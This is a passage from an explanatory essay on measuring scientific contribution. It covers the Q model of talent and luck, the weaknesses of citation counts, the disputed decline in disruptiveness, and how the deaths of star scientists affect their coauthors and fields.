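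A discovery is more like a single paper than the average of a scientist's papers, but prolific scientists get many chances to make one. Anyone who writes 100 papers will almost certainly have a very lucky project among them, so luck in the best project varies less from person to person than luck in a random one. Under the model, Q explains a little over half of the variance in the log citations of the top paper among people with 100 papers each. According to Sinatra and colleagues, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, and writing twice as many adds only about seven citations. A physicist with a Q of 10 can expect the best of 100 papers to get 250 citations.

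The variances and correlations that Sinatra and colleagues report imply that differences in the number of papers contribute more to the spread of career citation totals (0.33 on the log scale) than differences in Q do (0.21). Researchers with a higher Q also tend to publish more papers, with a correlation of about 0.34.

All of these numbers come from researchers with long careers. The 2,887 physicists had careers of at least 20 years with no long gaps, and they make up about 1% of the 236,884 authors in the database. If people with a low Q tend to leave early, the range of Q in the sample is too narrow and 18% is an underestimate. Staying may also depend partly on early luck, and Sinatra and colleagues found that people whose first papers were well cited were slightly more likely to stay. They report that the random-impact rule holds without the long-career requirement, but a career of only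 three papers gives very little information about Q.

### How well can anyone measure Q?

Forthmann (2023), in *Researcher capacity estimation based on the Q model*, fitted the model to 20,296 scientists from many disciplines, with no minimum career length. He estimated that luck accounts for about 80% of the variation in log citations, almost the same share as among the physicists. But both log Q and log p vary more in his data, and at least part of the extra variation in Q must come from mixing fields. A cell biologist gets more citations than a geometer for equally good work, and without a correction for field, this difference raises the cell biologist's estimated Q.

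He was mainly interested in reliability, the squared correlation between the estimated and true values of Q. It averages about 0.90. For an individual, it depends on the number of papers, according to the formula above.

| Papers | Q's share, physicists | Q's share, many disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% |
| 5 | 53% | 56% |
| 10 | 69% | 72% |
| 20 | 82% | 84% |
| 100 | 96% | 96% |

In psychological testing, an estimate is usually considered good enough for research when its reliability is above 0.64, and for decisions about individuals when it is above 0.81. Forthmann found that estimates of Q reach the first threshold after six or seven papers and the second after 15 to 17. Many applicants for a first permanent post have published too few papers to reach the second threshold.

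Even an accurate Q does little to help predict the next success. Forthmann estimated each person's Q from half of their papers and used it to predict the citations of the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual citations was only 0.22.

Even a reliable measurement may not measure ability. If everyone at a famous university got 50% more citations for the same work, their Q values would consistently be 50% too high. Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make something of a project, but say they don't know how much it depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the research community.

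"Luck" is just as loose a label. Forthmann points out that p is whatever remains of a paper's citations after accounting for its author's average. It includes chance, but also a particularly good idea or a problem that happened to suit the scientist. Research taste, or skill at choosing problems worth pursuing, is counted in Q if a scientist always has it, but as "luck" if she shows it only a few times.

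### Stars without talent

Reputation alone might produce the same pattern. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, starts from misprinted citations. When a wrong page number spreads from one reference list to the next, the later authors evidently copied the reference without looking up the paper. From such errors, he and a colleague had earlier estimated that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists.

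Copying on that scale produces cumulative advantage without anyone intending it, because a paper that appears in more reference lists is more likely to be copied from one. In Simkin's older model, scientists cite a few random papers and copy some of their references. This produces a realistic spread of citations between papers, but no author gets more of the highly cited papers than chance would give. The one-lottery model that Sinatra and colleagues rejected has the same failing.

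In the new version, the chance that somebody copies a citation depends on the cited author's standing, which Simkin sets equal to the logarithm of the author's total citations. He simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. The first round of citations goes to papers at random. In each later round, which stands for six months, citations are picked from the round before and copied with a probability proportional to the author's standing. In the final version, a tenth of the citations are self-citations. After 20 rounds, or ten years, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers in more than half of the simulations. Pure chance would produce that about once in 500 tries. The distributions of "Q" and "p" calculated from these simulated careers look much like the real ones.

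Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated the one-lottery model's curve in their case against it. They had reported that researchers whose other papers do well also have a better top paper, and that the one-lottery model fits this relationship very poorly. With the correct curve, the Q model still fits better, but by much less.

So neither a pattern that fits the Q model nor the simulation shows whether talent exists. All 25 papers of each simulated scientist appear at the same moment, so the simulation has no careers to check against the random-impact rule. If the papers appeared over a career, later ones would probably do noticeably better than earlier ones, which doesn't happen among the physicists. A scientist whose total rises from 100 to 1,000 citations becomes 1.5 times as likely to have a citation copied, because the logarithm of 1,000 is 1.5 times that of 100.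 Simkin also chose the logarithm and the self-citations partly for convenience or fit, and other choices might work better or worse.

### Telling talent from reputation

Pure luck is the easiest explanation to dismiss, because differences due to luck alone wouldn't persist. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q for 823 physicists, once from the earlier half of each physicist's papers and once from the later half. For 95% of them, the two values differed by no more than would be expected if Q were constant. So something about these scientists or their circumstances persists for decades.

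Prizes offer an independent check, since juries are supposed to judge the work and not count citations. In Sinatra and colleagues' data, Q identifies Nobel laureates among physicists better than total citations, the h-index or the citations of their most-cited paper, and the number of papers does worst. Simkin uses prizes to argue the other way, noting that only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, isn't one of them. But fewer than 1% of all mathematicians are on that list, so Abel winners are about 29 times as likely as other mathematicians to be on it, and Simkin grants that random citing can't explain this. Prizes are also less independent than they seem, because juries know who is famous.

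A cleaner test would hide the author's name. Azoulay and colleagues describe a natural experiment of this kind, which Simcoe and Waguespack reported in 2011. Engineers who propose internet standards send drafts to a public mailing list, and the announcements sometimes shorten the list of authors to "et al.", more or less at random. Fewer people downloaded a draft when "et al." hid a prominent author's name than when it hid an obscure author's name, so reputation affects who gets read. If scientists rated papers without seeing the authors' names, researchers with a high Q should still be rated highly if their Q came from ability, but should lose most of their advantage if it came from reputation.

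If Q were mainly reputation, a jump in prestige should lift a scientist's old papers as well as new ones, but the HHMI appointments did little for papers more than a year or so old. If Q were mainly resources, the Dutch grants should have raised the winners' output, but they didn't. These results favour the view that Q reflects something about the scientist, though both concern people who already had considerable reputation and support. A funder could test the effect of money much more broadly by drawing lots among all competent applicants, not only those at the cutoff. Even that wouldn't separate inborn ability from excellent early training, because scientists keep both wherever they go.

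## Do citation counts and disruption indices measure real contribution?

Q is calculated from citations, so it is only as good a measure of a scientist as citations are of her papers. Researchers may cite a paper because they built on its result, used its method, or disagreed with it, or because reviewers expect to see it cited. A citation count gives all of these citations the same weight.

### What distorts a citation count

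The number of citations a paper gets depends heavily on its field. Every entry in a reference list is a citation to some paper, so the average paper gets more citations in fields with long reference lists. A larger field produces more citations but also has more papers to cite, so size has little effect on the average. Size does limit the maximum, since a paper can't get 5,000 citations from a field that has published only 800 papers.

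Citations also lose value through inflation, as money does. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports that the median paper got 2 citations within five years in the 1980s and 9 by the 2000s. The total number of citations grows by about 5% a year, doubling roughly every 14 years, because scientists publish more papers and each paper has more references. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

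Some kinds of paper get more citations than their own findings would explain. A review summarises other people's results, and later authors often cite it instead of the original papers, which moves credit from the discoverers to the reviewer. A methods paper can collect a citation from everyone who uses the method. The method is a real contribution, but citation counts may rank it far above the discoveries that people made with it.

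If Simkin's estimate is right that scientists copy about 80% of citations from other reference lists, most citations aren't evidence that anybody read the cited paper. A few authors now cite papers that don't exist. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) describes an audit of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing, in which the share with a fabricated reference rose from 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in early 2026. But the audit found only 1,135 fabricated references among 21.6 million, too few to noticeably change anyone's citation total.

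Citation counts can also understate a paper's contribution, because some papers go unnoticed for years before attracting many citations. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026), in *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, estimate that about 0.01% of papers are such "sleeping beauties". Delayed recognition is therefore rare, but so are important papers, and the estimate excludes good work that nobody ever noticed.

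The most successful results may lose citations because of their success. Physicists use Maxwell's equations every day without citing his papers, since every reader already knows the equations. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". It affects the contributions that are most important to count when measuring the work of exceptional scientists.

### Comparing papers from different fields and years

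The standard correction for field and date is to divide a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009), in *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists*, used a version of this that also divides the credit among coauthors. A scientist's total is

$$C_s = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{a_i} \times \frac{c_i}{\bar{c}_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of citations to paper i, $\bar{c}_i$ is the average for comparable papers, and $a_i$ is the number of authors. They took papers from the same journal and year as the comparison. The invented example below uses field and year.

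| Paper | Citations | Field-and-year average | Normalised citations | Authors | Share per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell biology, 2005 | 120 | 40 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics, 2005 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mathematics, 1985 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The cell biology paper has ten times as many citations as the older mathematics paper, but each of its six authors gets a twelfth as much credit. Dividing the credit equally is crude, since one of the six may have done nearly all the work, but giving every author full credit would count the paper six times.

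A paper's normalised citation score depends heavily on the comparison group. A paper with 100 citations scores 1 in a journal where the average is 100 and 5 in a journal where the average is 20, so comparing within journals penalises people who publish in the most cited ones. Normalising by field and year sets the average of every field and year to 1. This is useful for comparing two geometers of the same generation, but it means normalised citations can't show that one field or decade contributed more than another.

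### Do experts agree with the counts?

Funding panels judge researchers partly by reading their work, so their decisions offer a check on citation counts. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin looked at non-review papers from 2022–2025 with a first or corresponding author in Ireland. They ranked researchers by how often their papers were among the top 10% by citations in a subject category. Researchers with more than one such paper in a year tended to have more in the following years. But the median winner of a grant from Research Ireland or the European Research Council either had no such paper or scored below the median researcher in the ranking.

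The threshold was easy to meet because most papers belong to several subject categories and need to be in the top 10% of only one, so about a quarter of all the papers passed. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin conclude that panels and citations pick out substantially different people.

This doesn't show whether the citation ranking or the panel is right. The ranking contains only people with at least one top paper, so its median is a demanding standard. A panel also judges a proposal for future work, and the ranking doesn't count papers a researcher wrote before moving to Ireland, which may be her best. Still, this result should make us less confident that citations pick the same people as expert reviewers.

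Citation measures look better when compared with prizes. Q helps to identify Nobel laureates, and Abel Prize winners are heavily overrepresented among highly cited mathematicians. Together with the Irish result, this suggests that citations can be used to identify a group containing many outstanding people, but not to reliably rank the people in it.

Citations should in principle measure the contributions of groups better than those of individuals, because errors that differ from paper to paper cancel out. Suppose one scientist's papers deserve 50% more citations than another's, and luck varies each paper's citations as much as Sinatra and colleagues estimated. If we compare one paper by each, the better scientist's paper has more citations only about 62% of the time. With 20 papers each, the better scientist has the higher average (on a log scale) about 91% of the time. With two departments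 that have 500 papers each and the same difference in quality, the better department is almost certain to have the higher average.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all of a group's papers share. If a department works on a fashionable topic or has a famous name, the average citation count of 500 papers will be a very precise estimate of something other than their contribution.

### The disruption index

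A paper with many citations may have opened a new line of work or added something useful to an old one. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed an index to distinguish the two. They reasoned that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the work it built on.

To calculate the index for a paper, one takes the later works published within some period, usually five years, and sorts them into three groups. $N_F$ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and $N_R$ is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The index is

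$$CD = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

It runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its references, to 1, when nobody cites the references at all.

Suppose a paper has 20 references. Over five years, 30 works cite only the paper, 10 cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and 60 cite only the references. The disruption index is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.20. If the database has lost some of the 20 references, some works that cited both will seem to cite only the paper, and many works that cited only the references will disappear from the calculation.

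| References in the database | Only the paper | Both | Only the references | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 10 of the 20 | 34 | 6 | 25 | 0.43 |
| None | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With no recorded references, any paper with at least one citation gets the maximum score of 1. If the first two groups were swapped, so that 10 works cited only the paper and 30 cited both it and its references, the true score would be −0.20, but losing the references would still change it to 1.

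Missing references are common. *Dimensions* (2023), which describes how to calculate the index for a large bibliographic database of that name, reports that 13 million publications in the database have no references because it never received the necessary information.

Even with complete data, researchers would still have to choose a formula for the disruption index. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) lists versions that give more weight to highly cited papers or ignore weak links between papers. It finds no clear reason to prefer one definition, and the versions may give different results.

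The disruption index gives higher scores, on average, to work that experts consider important. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, report that Nobel-winning papers have a mean score of 0.131, compared with 0.040 for the average paper. For patents, a set of 37 landmark inventions averages 0.270, compared with 0.123 for all patents. However, even the Nobel papers' mean is much closer to 0 than to 1. Part of the gap between Nobel and average papers may come from age, because prize-winning papers are probably older than the average paper, and older papers score higher.

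The meaning of the index may also depend on the field. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises a study by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that in the social sciences a high score usually comes from relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore each other. An author can get a high score by renaming an old idea and not citing its source.

### Has science become less disruptive?

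In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used the index to argue in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive. They analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. According to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026), the average score fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to near zero. This became the best-known result based on the index, and the dispute over it helps clarify what the index measures.

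#### The papers with no references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that the original graphs of the scores were missing their highest values. A bug in the plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, although the averages still included them.

When Holst and colleagues removed these papers and patents, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. The original database, Web of Science, isn't open, so they checked reference lists in SciSciNet, which is. There, 97% of the papers that scored 1 had no recorded references. They looked up the original documents for 100 of these papers and 100 patents of the same kind, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

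A small share of papers with no recorded references can move the average disruption score a great deal. Suppose all other papers average 0.02 every year. If 10% of an early year's papers have no recorded references and score 1, that year's average is about 0.12. If better record-keeping later cuts the share to 1%, the average falls by about three quarters, to 0.03, even though the science hasn't changed.

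About 4.3% of papers in the original data scored exactly 1, which adds 0.043 to the average. If the average of 0.040 that Park and colleagues quote covers the same papers, the rest average slightly below zero.

Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains when these papers are excluded. Using SciSciNet scores that leave out works with no references, they found that the average paper's score still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. On the same kind of scale, team size rose by 28 points over that period and international collaboration by 7. They also ran Holst and colleagues' statistical model, which separates works with no references from the rest, on the original data. The predicted score fell by 0.082 for papers, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

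They also found serious problems in SciSciNet. About 23% of its works score exactly 1, compared with 4.3% in Web of Science. About a fifth of the sampled works that they could match to another database were not research. These included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, corrections and similar items. SciSciNet also contains 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Captain Underpants* books. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. The other three were not in the original analysis. The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many references were missing from the data that Park and colleagues used in 2023.

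Park and colleagues are right that some papers without references belong in the analysis, and they give Dennis Gabor's paper on holography and the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement as examples. Removing every paper with a score of 1, as Holst and colleagues did for Web of Science, also removes papers that really were highly disruptive, so it would shrink the measured decline even if some of that decline were real.

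But their evidence for a *large* decline is weaker than it looks. With more than 22 million papers, even a tiny change is statistically significant. Percentiles make changes look bigger because most scores are bunched near zero, so a slight shift moves a paper past many others. Park and colleagues point out that 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. If scores from different decades were comparable, an ordinary paper from 1945 would be nearly as disruptive as Nobel-winning work. It seems more likely that the same score means different things in different decades.

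Their test also covers only papers with no recorded references, but a paper with 3 of its 20 references in the database gets an inflated score too. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, found a related problem in the patent data, which omitted early patents' references to older patents. After they restored these references, the decline was much smaller, and the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980.

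#### Longer reference lists

Perfect records wouldn't answer the objection of Petersen and colleagues, whose 2025 paper blames citation inflation. They rewrite the index as

$$CD = \frac{(N_F - N_B)/(N_F + N_B)}{1 + N_R/(N_F + N_B)}$$

The top of this fraction always lies between −1 and 1, but the bottom has no upper limit. A paper with 50 references gives later works many more chances to cite one of its references than a paper with 7 does, but no more chances to cite the paper itself. So $N_R$ grows faster than the other two groups as reference lists get longer, and the score moves towards zero. In the earlier example, the top is 20/40, or 0.5, and the bottom is 1 + 60/40, or 2.5, which gives a score of 0.20. If the number of works citing only the references doubles to 120, the score drops to 0.125, even though the same works cite the paper.

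Petersen and colleagues simulated a growing citation network to test this. When reference lists grew at the real rate, the average score fell about as much as in the 2023 study. The decline reversed when they stopped the lists from growing. This shows that longer lists are enough to produce the decline, but a simulation can't rule out other contributing causes.

They also compared two kinds of article published in the journal *PNAS* from 2011–2015. Articles in its longer, online-only format averaged 57 references, and the others averaged 41. The longer articles had scores slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference. Authors who chose the longer format may have had a different kind of result to report, but the two groups were very similar in team size and citations.

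They analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995–2015, controlling for the number of references, and found that disruptiveness rose slightly from 2005 to 2015. The change is too small to matter, and the data don't cover the first fifty years of the supposed decline.

Park and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation. They compared the real citation network with randomly shuffled versions that kept each paper's number of references and citations. In their reply, they also used a version of the index without $N_R$, which avoids the problem of the growing denominator. With this version, the score still declines in the real network but stays flat in the shuffled ones.

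The flat line can't show how much of the decline longer reference lists would cause in a real network, where authors cite related papers together. After shuffling, almost no work cites both a paper and one of its references, so nearly every paper scores close to 1, whatever the year.

Suppose a work that cites a paper has a 2% chance of also citing each of the paper's references. If the paper has 10 references, about 18% of the works citing it will cite at least one of them, and the score without $N_R$ is 0.63. If the paper has 50 references, the share is about 64% and the score is −0.27. The first paper looks disruptive and the second consolidating, even though citing habits are the same in both cases.

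Comparisons between famous papers have the same weakness. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA has a disruption score of 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome has a score of −0.017. Researchers have used the pair to illustrate the difference between disruptive and developing work, but Petersen and colleagues point out that the DNA paper has 6 references and the genome paper has 452.

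#### Where the dispute stands

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, more than three years after the original study. The critique's title is now milder and says that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the critique, still holds that almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected, according to VUB, his university in Brussels. He adds that this doesn't show science is becoming *more* groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, counts more than 100 independent studies that find declining disruptiveness. Many use some form of the same index and can share its faults, but others use text or economic data rather than citations.

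Curry and Waltman consider the dispute unsettled and partly blame the closed database, which left each side criticising the other for using different data. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* also leaves the question open. Missing references probably caused part of the original decline, and some decline probably remains after accounting for them. But nobody has shown that the remaining decline comes from science becoming less original rather than from reference lists getting longer, so the index is a poor way to compare papers written decades apart.

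This also affects claims about individuals. A study of 12.5 million scientists, described in Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*, finds that people produce less disruptive work as they age. Because reference lists have grown longer over time, a scientist's citation-based disruption score would tend to drift towards zero over a career even if their originality stayed the same. The study's finding that older researchers cite older papers doesn't depend on this score.

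### How unequal is contribution, if citations are only a proxy?

Citations can make scientists' contributions look more unequal than they are, because fame, copying and luck widen the gaps in citation counts. Suppose the top 10% of scientists get half of all citations, the distribution is lognormal, and half of the variance in the logarithm of citations is unrelated to contribution. The 10% who contribute most would then account for about 35% of the total contribution. The 10% with the most citations, who are partly different people, would account for only about 26%.

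Citations can also understate differences in contribution. A later author cites a paper once whether it supplied a passing remark or the method that made the project possible, and may not cite a fundamental result at all. Suppose citations rise only with the square root of contribution, so that work a hundred times as valuable gets ten times as many citations. With the same citation data and no effect from luck or reputation, the top tenth would account for about 90% of the total contribution.

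Both errors probably occur at once, and citation data can't show which is larger. So a scientist with a hundred times a colleague's citations hasn't necessarily contributed a hundred times as much, or even more than the colleague. Rankings of individuals with similar counts mean very little, and so do comparisons of disruption scores from different decades.

Other claims are more reliable. The finding that a few authors write a large share of papers doesn't depend on citations. Chance alone can't easily explain large, lasting differences in citations between people in the same field and generation, and groups chosen for very high citations contain far more than their share of prize winners. Citations are also more useful in difference-in-differences studies, because inflation and gaps in the records affect the treated and comparison groups in much the same way.

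## What is lost when a star scientist dies?

Citation counts show very little of what a scientist does for her colleagues. Changes in their work after she dies unexpectedly are better evidence. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied these changes in the American life sciences to measure spillovers, the S in the formula for counterfactual contribution. Azoulay was also first author of the study of Howard Hughes appointments, which was about prestige.

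### Finding the stars and their coauthors

Azoulay and colleagues started with 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Scientists qualified if they were in the top 5% for grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, were among the most cited in a broad field, held at least 17 patents, or belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Younger scientists could also qualify through a Howard Hughes appointment, an NIH award that extends the grants of top-scoring applicants, or a major prize for new investigators.

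Of this group, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. Azoulay and colleagues looked up the causes of death, mostly in obituaries, and removed 136 people whose deaths were foreseeable, because a long illness might have slowed the star's work for years and given collaborators time to make other plans. On average, the remaining 112 died at 57, with about 140 papers and $11 million in NIH grants. Their career citations ranged from 435 to almost 39,000.

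The next step was to find everyone at an American medical school who had written a paper with one of these stars. There were 5,267 coauthors, an average of 47 per star. This count leaves out students who never became faculty members, coauthors in other countries, and anyone whose name could belong to two people. For Jeffrey Isner, a pioneer of gene therapy who died of a heart attack at 54, the search produced 355 matches, of which only 177 had unambiguous names.

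Most of these relationships were slight. The median coauthor had written one paper with the star, and on average nine years had passed since their last joint paper.

Azoulay and colleagues then looked for a counterpart for each coauthor among people who had worked with a star who didn't die. They sorted the candidates into 51,200 cells by six characteristics: the year of their degree, the number of papers they had written with the star, the time since the last one, their output that year, their career output, and the star's citations. They paired each coauthor of a dead star with someone from the same cell, choosing at random if there were several. The cells are coarse (degree years come in three-year bands, for example) because finer ones would often be empty. Adding one yes-or-no characteristic would have cut the share of coauthors with a counterpart from 96% to about 70%. Up to the deaths,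 the output of the two groups had followed the same path, as difference-in-differences requires.

### A loss without recovery

To account for quality, Azoulay and colleagues weighted each paper by its journal's impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations to the journal's recent papers. One paper in a journal with an impact factor of 10 counts as much as five in journals with a factor of 2. This treats all papers in a journal as equally good, but the resulting error should be about the same in both groups.

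They estimated the effect with an equation of this form:

$$E[y] = \exp(\beta A + \text{age} + \text{year} + \text{pair})$$

Here y is a coauthor's weighted output in a given year, and A is 1 if the star has died and 0 otherwise. The other terms let output vary with the coauthor's career age and the calendar year, and give each pair of coauthor and star its own baseline. The estimate of β is −0.086, so output after a death is $e^{-0.086}$, or 0.918, times what it would otherwise have been, a fall of 8.2%.

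Some of the missing papers are ones the coauthor would have written with the star. Excluding joint papers, output falls by 5.3%. This figure and the one for all papers are the source of the usual summary that coauthors lose 5 to 8% of their output. That range understates the uncertainty. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors, run from about 4% to 13% for all papers and from about 1% to 10% for papers without the star.

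The gap became statistically clear three or four years after the death, kept growing, and showed no sign of closing in the 15 years that Azoulay and colleagues could follow. Grief would more plausibly have caused a sharp drop and then a recovery. The delay makes sense if coauthors take a few years to use up the last ideas they got from the star, or if they struggle only when they next apply for a grant, since NIH grants typically last three to five years. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues assigned random false dates of death in the comparison group and found no effect.

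Citation data for individual papers were available only for the 28% of coauthors who were themselves in the elite group. After a star's death, these coauthors' output of papers in the top 1% by citations fell by about 15%, while their output of less cited papers fell by 6 to 9%.

### Did the coauthors lose ideas, access or skills?

A star's death could hurt her coauthors by depriving them of a skill that nobody else on the team has, a source of ideas, or someone who could put in a good word with a funder or an editor. How much science loses depends on which of these she provided. If she mainly helped them win grants, other people will win those grants after her death, and science may lose very little.

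If missing skills were the explanation, the people who worked most closely and most recently with the star should have lost the most. They did lose slightly more, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Coauthors with ten or more joint papers seem to have written about 6% more without the star, presumably because they found new partners, though this estimate is also imprecise. People with only one or two joint papers wrote about 5.5% less of their independent work. Most of them were no longer on a team with the star, so a gap in their current team can't explain that decline.

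Azoulay and colleagues tested the other explanations by comparing coauthors who differed in their relationship to the star or in the kind of star they had lost. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients.

| Characteristic | Coauthors with it | Other coauthors |
|---|---|---|
| Among the quarter closest to the star in topic | −17% | −6% |
| Star in the top quarter of the elite for citations | −11% | −3% |
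| Star in the top quarter of the elite for NIH funding | −9% | −7% |
| At the same institution as the star | −5% | −9% |
| Former student or postdoc of the star | −3% | −8% |
| Both always in the middle of the author list | +1% | −9% |

Closeness in topic is the share of a coauthor's subject keywords that also appear on the star's papers, ignoring joint papers. Librarians at the National Library of Medicine assign these keywords from a list of about 25,000. Azoulay and colleagues illustrate the measure with Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally, bitter rivals who shared a Nobel Prize in 1977. Of the 220 keywords on Guillemin's papers from the preceding five years, 147 also appeared on Schally's, so his closeness to Schally is 0.67. Schally had 534 keywords, including the same 147, so his closeness to Guillemin is 0.28.

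The table shows the pattern we would expect if the coauthors lost ideas. Those who worked on the star's topics lost the most, and the star's citations seem to matter more than her budget. Being in the same building made no clear difference. The people in the last row lost nothing. They had shared papers with the star only when both names were in the middle of a long author list, so they may hardly have known her.

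But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only the difference by topic is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only barely. (Azoulay and colleagues give the loss for the closest quarter as 12.2%, which seems to be the extra loss compared with the others.) The evidence against the access explanation is weaker still. Azoulay and colleagues found no larger loss when the star had sat on an NIH panel that scores grant applications, but only about five of the 112 stars had done so in their last five years. The estimate is compatible with an extra loss of about 8% for these stars' coauthors. They had no data on the stars' influence over journal editors. They describe their case for the ideas explanation as circumstantial, which seems right.

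Coauthors who had no other elite collaborator lost about 15% of their output after the star died. Having their own NIH grant didn't protect coauthors. But those who were members of the National Academy of Sciences, Howard Hughes investigators, winners of the NIH award, or more than 25 years into their careers lost almost nothing. So stars seem to have mainly benefited younger and less eminent colleagues.

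Coauthorship is also an incomplete record of help. A scientist may read a colleague's draft or suggest a better experiment and be thanked only in the acknowledgements. Azoulay and colleagues mention that Alexander Oettl adapted their approach to immunologists, using acknowledgements to measure helpfulness. A sample chosen by grants, citations, patents and prizes would probably miss a generous scientist with a modest publication list, even though she might matter more to her colleagues than a prolific one who keeps to herself.

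### Similar colleagues and different ones

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, revisited the question of skills with a different sample. They looked for life scientists with more than 50 papers whose output fell within two years from over 20 papers a year to fewer than three. Of the 102 they found, 63 died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, while still active. These stars had 9,006 coauthors who had also published without them. Some coauthors had worked with more than one star, so there were 9,263 star-coauthor pairs.

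For each pair, Si and Wang measured how different the two people's expertise was. They first calculated a distance between every two journals, which is 0 if the journals cite the same literature in the same proportions and 1 if they have no cited journals in common. The distance between two researchers is then the average over all combinations of one paper by each:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{\sum_a \sum_b n_i^a \, n_j^b \, d_{ab}}{n_i \, n_j}$$

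Here $n_i^a$ is the number of papers that researcher i published in journal a, $n_i$ is her total, and $d_{ab}$ is the distance between journals a and b. Suppose the star published only in journal a, the coauthor published half her papers in a and half in b, and the two journals are 0.6 apart. If we pair each of the star's papers with each of the coauthor's, half the pairs have a distance of 0 and half have 0.6, so the researchers are 0.3 apart.

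After the star's death, the number of highly cited papers fell clearly only for coauthors with similar expertise. The total number of papers fell for the most similar 40% of coauthors and the most different 15%, while those in between did comparatively well. Si and Wang argue that similar colleagues share ideas, which good papers depend on, whereas very different colleagues contribute skills that are hard to replace. If they are right, missing skills explain the loss for a minority of coauthors, and the earlier study's comparisons by number and date of joint papers would not have identified them.

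The result for similar colleagues agrees with the earlier study and is fairly believable, but the result for very different ones is less so. Si and Wang chose the three groups after looking at a plot of the results, although they report that other cutoffs give the same picture. When they analysed the most different group separately, its output appeared to rise in a linear model but not in a model designed for counts. The index also partly measures breadth. Two people who each publish half of their papers in a and half in b have identical publication records, but the formula still puts them 0.3 apart. Some of the "different" coauthors may therefore be people who, like the star, publish in many kinds of journal.

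### What happens to the star's field

These studies follow the people who knew the star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) follows the star's research topics instead, so it can include scientists who never worked with the star. It uses nearly the same definition of a star and covers 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. This larger group has no age limit and includes people who died after a long illness. The median age at death was 61.

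To define a topic, Azoulay and colleagues took every paper from the star's last five years on which she was the last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. They then used the "related articles" function of PubMed, the main database of medical research, to find other papers on the same subject as each one. The function compares keywords, titles and abstracts but ignores citations and coauthorship, so it doesn't favour papers by people close to the star.

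Each resulting group of papers is one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003, was last author of 12 papers in his final five years, so he has 12 subfields. One of them consists of 72 papers related to a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores. The 452 stars have 3,076 subfields, which are very small areas of research, averaging about 76 papers each when the star died. Half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star share no papers.

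For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by living stars. They matched each of these papers to one by a star who had died. The two papers appeared in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars were at most five years apart in age.

Relative to the subfields of living stars, papers by the star's former collaborators in the subfield fell by 20.7% after the death, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, they would therefore write about 9 instead of 11, and everyone else about 97 instead of 89, for a total of about 105. The direct estimate for all authors together is also a rise of about 5%, but it isn't clearly different from zero. Activity was declining in both groups of subfields, as topics tend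 to fade, but it declined more slowly where the star had died.

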